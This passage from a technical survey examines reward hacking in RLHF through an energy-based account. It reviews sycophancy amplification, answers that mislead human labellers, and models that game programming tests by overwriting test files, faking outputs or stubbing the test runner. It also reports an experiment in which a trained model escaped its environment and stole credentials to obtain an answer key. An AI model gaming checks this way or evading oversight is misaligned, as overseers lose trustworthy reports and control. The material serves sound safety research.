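GARDO learned as much as training without a penalty and lost far less image quality. The other parts of the method contributed too. Without the extra weight for unusual images, the HPSv3 score on the instruction task was 8.61.

Longer training on the text task, from 600 to 1,400 steps, raised accuracy to 0.96 but lowered the HPSv3 score to 9.51. Some drift is to be expected, because most images carry no penalty and the reference keeps moving. The method also depends on its auxiliary scorers, which would miss any error they shared with the training reward and might flag a plain image with correct text because it is less attractive. GARDO flags doubtful samples as the policy produces them and does not predict them in advance.

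### Signals from the policy itself

If a policy has already been hacking its reward, its behaviour contains evidence of what it learned to optimise. *IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs the reward from that behaviour. The method mixes one response from the trained policy with several from the policy before reinforcement learning, and trains a network to pick out the trained policy's response. This is noise-contrastive estimation with the earlier policy as the noise distribution, so an ideal network would recover r/β up to a constant for each prompt.

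In five tests with a known reward, the reconstructed scores had a rank correlation of 0.81 to 0.89 with the real ones. New policies trained on the reconstruction won 45.8% to 49.2% of comparisons with the originals, where 50% would mean a judge could not tell them apart. Beigi and colleagues then split the reconstructed reward into features and identified those that contributed unusually heavily to the scores of known hacks. Using these features, a hacked response ranked above a normal one 86% to 91% of the time, compared with 68% to 72% using the original proxy score.

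IR³ detects reward hacking after training. It needs roughly 100 to 500 known examples of the hack, which limits its use against unfamiliar hacks. Because it learns from the trained policy's responses, it offers little evidence about errors the policy has not yet found.

*The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a signal that appears during training. This signal, called "energy loss", is the sum of the absolute values in the policy's hidden state before its final layer, minus the same sum after that layer. It measures a change in the size of the hidden state. It is unrelated to the energy of an energy-based model and does not define a probability for any response.

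Energy loss rose during reinforcement learning in all the models tested, and was especially high in responses that GPT-4 labelled as hacked. On one general test set, penalising the increase produced better responses than PPO with a KL penalty in 51% of comparisons and worse ones in 20%, with the rest tied. The evidence linking energy loss to hacking comes from responses already written, so it shows that energy loss can be used to detect hacking but doesn't show whether it can be used to predict it.

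Other signals are based on unusual internal representations of responses. Wang and colleagues describe one that measures how far extreme outliers lie from the main cluster of responses. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025), a hacking detector determined when to stop training, and the resulting policy did better than one trained with a KL penalty. Such a detector works only after suspicious responses appear, but that can be early enough to save the training run.

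## Reward hacking that this model does not explain

The energy-based account of reward hacking combines a theorem with two claims that can fail independently. The theorem is that the optimal policy has the exponential form π_ref·exp(r/β)/Z, and it holds for any reward. The coverage claim is that the reward model's worst scoring errors fall on responses that its training data hardly sampled. The sampling claim is that unfinished optimisation hides those errors for a time. Several common kinds of reward hacking do not fit these two claims.

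### Biased labels in well-covered data

If labellers consistently favour a fault, collecting more of their labels makes the reward model fit that preference more precisely. Suppose a user states a false belief, and π_ref agrees with it 30% of the time and corrects it 70% of the time. Labellers prefer the agreeing answer in 60% of comparisons. With unlimited data, the Bradley–Terry model scores the agreeing answer ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41 points, higher than the correction. The optimal policy then agrees 39% of the time at β = 1 and 96% of the time at β = 0.1. The earlier coverage arithmetic does not apply to this error, because both kinds of answer appear many times in the data.

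Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a general version of this result, assuming unlimited comparisons and a policy that reaches the exact optimum. (Sycophancy is their term for agreeing with a user's false belief.) If π_ref agrees with probability p, optimisation changes that probability by

p(1 − p)·(m₁ − m₀)/Z,

where m₁ and m₀ are the averages of exp(r/β) over agreeing and correcting answers. When the two averages are close, the change is largest if π_ref already gives both answers fairly often. The spurious response in the running example, by contrast, began at one in a million.

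Shapira and colleagues tested the theory on factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, a language model wrote 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses, and public reward models scored them. Agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. On those questions, best-of-N selected agreeing responses more often as N grew, while on the others it did so less often. A modest sample was enough to predict which way optimisation would shift the policy. The theorem works well here, but the coverage claim fails, and there is little for the sampling claim to explain because the error is visible from the start.

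In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) measured flattery more strictly in five reward models. They kept only the questions on which a reward model scored the correct answer highest when the user expressed no opinion, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The suggestion made the reward models favour the user's wrong answer on 24% to 63% of these questions. Removing a single direction from a reward model's internal representation reduced several simpler biases, but using this method to reduce agreement with wrong suggestions had side effects, such as less agreement with correct ones.

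*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) isolated the effect of length by rewriting answers to 100 questions that people had put to chatbots. A language model made each answer wordier, and a second rewrite produced a shorter version for comparison, so that both versions carried the marks of rewriting. The preference models favoured the wordier version 60.1% of the time. Three people also judged each pair. Across length and four other features, the models disagreed with the majority of the judges in 39.4% of cases.

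The link to the training labels is clearest for lists. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, when only one answer contained a list, labellers chose that answer 65.5% of the time. The evidence for length is indirect. Fein and colleagues compared correct mathematical answers of about 170 words with padded versions of about 480, and measured how often each scored higher than an incorrect answer. An older reward model favoured padding, but several newer ones penalised it, sometimes enough to score a short wrong answer above a padded correct one. Developers had trained those newer models on data curated to remove the preference for length, so the direction of the error seems to follow the preferences in the training data.

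Bharadwaj and colleagues reduced the biases by adding training pairs in which the preferred answer beat a deliberately wordy, vague or otherwise exaggerated version of the rejected one. Average disagreement with human judges fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, but disagreement fell by only 3.4 percentage points for length and rose slightly for flattery. The new pairs helped because they favoured different answers from the old ones, rather than adding more judgements of the same kind.

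Replacing human labellers with an AI model does not necessarily remove the bias. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) fitted a reward to the preferences of a language model that judged answers under a written constitution. The fitted reward favoured sycophancy even though the constitution explicitly discouraged it. The paper suggests restricting the signs of the reward's coefficients so that flattery can't get a positive weight, whatever the labels favour.

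### Answers that mislead the labellers

A wrong answer can also score well because it persuades people that it is right. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) had people judge whether a model's answers were correct, before and after RLHF. In all three settings, people judged more answers correct after RLHF, although the share that were correct barely changed.

| Task and reward | Rise in human approval | Judges' error rate before RLHF | After RLHF |
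|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Question answering, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The persuasive answers may well have been rare under π_ref, in which case the coverage claim would be partly right about where the error lies. It would still be wrong about the remedy, because iterated RLHF corrects a reward model only if labellers can recognise bad answers. If developers asked these judges to label the new policy's answers, many of the labels would confirm the reward model's mistake.

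The gold-scorer experiments give only limited support to the coverage claim, because a gold scorer's labels may contain random noise but not a systematic preference for bad answers. Wolf and colleagues found that labels on the policy's own responses prevented a collapse, but their labeller could not be fooled. The result is good evidence that gaps in the data can cause overoptimisation, but it cannot show how much of the reward hacking in deployed systems comes from those gaps.

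Errors on covered data can be hard to tell from bad labels. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti et al., 2025) examined an open reward model trained on 160,800 pairs about helpfulness and harmlessness. The model scored the rejected answer higher in 26% of those pairs. That figure alone doesn't prove that the scores are wrong, because a perfect reward model would disagree with 27% of Bradley–Terry labels if the better answer's true reward were one point higher in every pair. GPT-4 Turbo also judged the pairs. It agreed with the human label on 86% of the pairs where the reward model agreed with the label both before and after training, but on only 34% of those where the reward model disagreed both times. Many of the apparent errors are therefore probably doubtful labels.

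### Programmed rewards

For programming tasks, developers often replace the reward model with a program that runs tests and rewards answers that pass. This program is not trained on examples, so there is no training data to check for gaps. A policy that passes the tests without solving the problem exploits a faulty specification. Shapira and colleagues draw the same distinction. They treat a bias in a learned reward as a reflection of the labellers' preferences, and a bias in a programmed reward as a specification failure.

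Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, trained two large open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120b, on programming tasks with exploitable tests, without telling the models about the exploits. The models learned to overwrite test files, print the expected outputs, and define objects that count as equal to everything. In one set of tasks, Yudelson and Ivanov varied the tests so that no single trick would work everywhere. GPT-OSS-120b found one anyway, replacing the program that ran the commands with a dummy that always reported success.

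These runs had no KL penalty, so the exponential formula does not describe their target. The coverage claim doesn't apply either, which leaves only the sampling claim.

In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) trained four open models on programming-contest problems that they had made vulnerable to three exploits. They described the exploits in the prompt and told the models not to use them. They trained the models with no penalty (β = 0) and with weak penalties (β = 0.005 and 0.02). All four models learned to hack the tests at most of these settings.

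This is unsurprising given the formula. Passing the tests earned 4 points, which at β = 0.02 multiplies the odds of a passing answer over a failing one by e^200, or about 10⁸⁷. A penalty this weak cannot keep any plausible exploit out of the optimal policy. The training algorithm rescales rewards within each group of attempts, so the effective multiplier would differ.

The formula also predicts that hacking should be most common on hard problems. Under a pass-or-fail reward, π* keeps the passing answers in the same proportions as π_ref. If π_ref hacks the tests in 1% of attempts, hacks make up 2% of the passing answers on a problem that it solves honestly half of the time, and 91% on a problem that it solves honestly once in 1,000 attempts. Golechha and colleagues had removed the easy problems to make training more efficient, which would have made hacks a larger share of the rewarded answers.

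The sampling claim fits programmed rewards better than the coverage claim does. Tests can contain an exploit throughout training that the policy never tries. In another experiment, Golechha and colleagues removed the descriptions from the prompt and instead first fine-tuned the models on about 70,000 synthetic documents about the exploits. The two Olmo models then learned to hack and the two GPT-OSS models did not, although the tests had the same flaws. Yudelson and Ivanov saw a similar difference on one set of tasks, where GPT-OSS-120b learned to skip the tests but Kimi K2.5 never found an exploit. In these cases, a training run without hacking is weak evidence that the reward is sound, just as good samples from a short Markov chain are weak evidence that the energy is correct.

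More preference data would not fix a faulty test. In a 2026 assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic reports that it has renewed its efforts to fix or remove training environments that reward misbehaviour, and says reward hacking becomes harder to reduce as models advance.

### Changed behaviour on other tasks

The exponential formula defines a separate distribution for each prompt. The training objective averages the reward and KL penalty only over responses to the training prompts, so two policies that behave identically on those prompts have the same objective value, however differently they behave on others. If learning to hack one task changes a model's behaviour on another, the cause must lie in how the network generalises.

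In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported a large change of this kind in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. Anthropic first gave models information about exploits, through synthetic documents or prompts. According to Golechha and colleagues, models that then learned to hack Anthropic's own programming environments went on to misbehave in unrelated tests. Yudelson and Ivanov list sabotage, cooperation with malicious users, and pretending to be aligned among the results. The effect is called emergent misalignment because nobody trained the models to do these things.

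Later attempts with open models gave weaker results. Golechha and colleagues found consistent hacking but inconsistent misalignment. After document training and reinforcement learning, the Olmo models' average misalignment score across six evaluations ranged from 5.7% to 12.8%. Most of the increase came from one evaluation, Frame Colleague, where the rate ranged from 15% to 65%. The documents were partly responsible, since they raised two of the four models' overall scores before any reinforcement learning.

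Yudelson and Ivanov used no such documents and found almost no misalignment on the same kind of evaluations. Their models hacked more often in new environments, but mainly in programming tasks or where it was obvious how to earn a high score. Yudelson and Ivanov suspect that the documents encourage a model to treat reward hacking as a single trait, possibly a malicious one. Supervised fine-tuning on insecure code produced broader misalignment in both models, so they were capable of it.

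A larger experiment at Anthropic suggests that the presence of a grader affects whether a model misbehaves. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model the size of Anthropic's Opus models on 80 production environments they knew were hackable. In simulated security exercises, the model broke out of its test environment, stole credentials and attacked outside systems to obtain an answer key. The checkpoint it was trained from never carried out an unauthorised attack. Yet the trained model appeared aligned in evaluations that had no clear grader or no rewarded way to misbehave.

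Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested the role of the grader directly in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on documents with opposite accounts of what its grader rewards, then compared the copies' behaviour. They mainly tested checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement-learning run that included no safety training. In one task, the model had to choose between keeping a promise to be honest and breaking it to finish the work.

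| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when documents described a grader that rewards completion | When they described a grader that rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

They also tested versions of GPT-OSS-120b that other researchers had trained to hack rewards. These versions' behaviour shifted towards the grader's supposed preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

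Another reason the energy-based account does not cover these shifts is that, in its formula, a policy depends on the scores that responses actually receive. Højmark and colleagues changed the model's behaviour by changing what it had read about the scores, without rewarding it on the test tasks.

Any policy is optimal for its own implicit reward, β·ln(π/π_ref), so one could still assign an energy to the new behaviour. But that reward can be calculated only after seeing the policy's responses, so it describes the change without predicting it. The training reward is not enough to predict it either. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* used 26 kinds of exploitable test. Fine-tuning on some exploits made GPT-OSS models use unfamiliar ones more often whether or not the prompt asked them to hack, while Qwen models did so only when asked.

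### How widely to define a spurious region

The best reply to these cases is that the cause of an error does not matter. If a bad response receives a high reward, its energy is too low, whether the error came from missing data, biased labellers or a careless test. The definition of a spurious low-energy region already covers such errors, because it includes responses with low true reward as well as responses unlike the data. Wang and colleagues take a similarly broad view in their survey, which defines a "proxy gap" as the difference between true and proxy reward and applies it to human labels, AI judges and programmed tests.

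The wider definition has real advantages. The takeover condition works equally well for flattery, for the apologies that one reward model overrated, and for a hacked test if training includes a KL penalty. Some remedies also work without any knowledge of the cause. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest correction that stops optimisation from increasing agreement with false beliefs, in the sense that the corrected policy stays as close as possible to the original optimum in KL divergence. It subtracts

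λ = β·ln(m₁/m₀)

from the score of every agreeing answer whenever m₁ exceeds m₀. In the example where labellers favour agreement 60% of the time, λ is 0.41, which cancels the lead and returns agreement to 30%. The correction requires a reliable way to detect agreement, and Shapira and colleagues did not test it in training.

But under the wider definition, the statement that reward hacking exploits spurious low-energy regions can hardly be false. If optimisation raises the mean proxy reward r and lowers the mean true reward r_true, the mean of r − r_true must rise. Every reward hack thus shifts probability towards responses that the scorer overrates more, and finding another hack therefore adds no support to the theory.

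The narrower definition requires the error to come from a gap in the training data. It therefore predicts that hacks will be unusual in the preference data and that more labels from the same people will remove them. Neither prediction holds for flattery. The wider definition makes neither prediction, so a developer cannot use it to decide whether to collect more labels, find better-informed labellers or rewrite the test.

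The boundary between the two kinds of error is not always sharp. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model against a reward model while subtracting a penalty for length. Responses became shorter, as intended, but also more confident, and accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell. Without the length penalty, confidence and accuracy did not change. Short answers and confident answers are both common, so neither feature alone looks like a blind spot, but the combination that the policy learned may have been rare in the reward model's data.

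Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no test on a fixed set of responses can reliably distinguish removing a bias from moving it elsewhere, even if the developer knows the true reward of every response in the set. The difference appears only on responses from the newly optimised policy. Trying to correct a bias in well-covered data can thus lead to an error outside that data. The narrow definition is therefore more useful when it refers to combinations of features, although checking whether a dataset covers them is then much harder.
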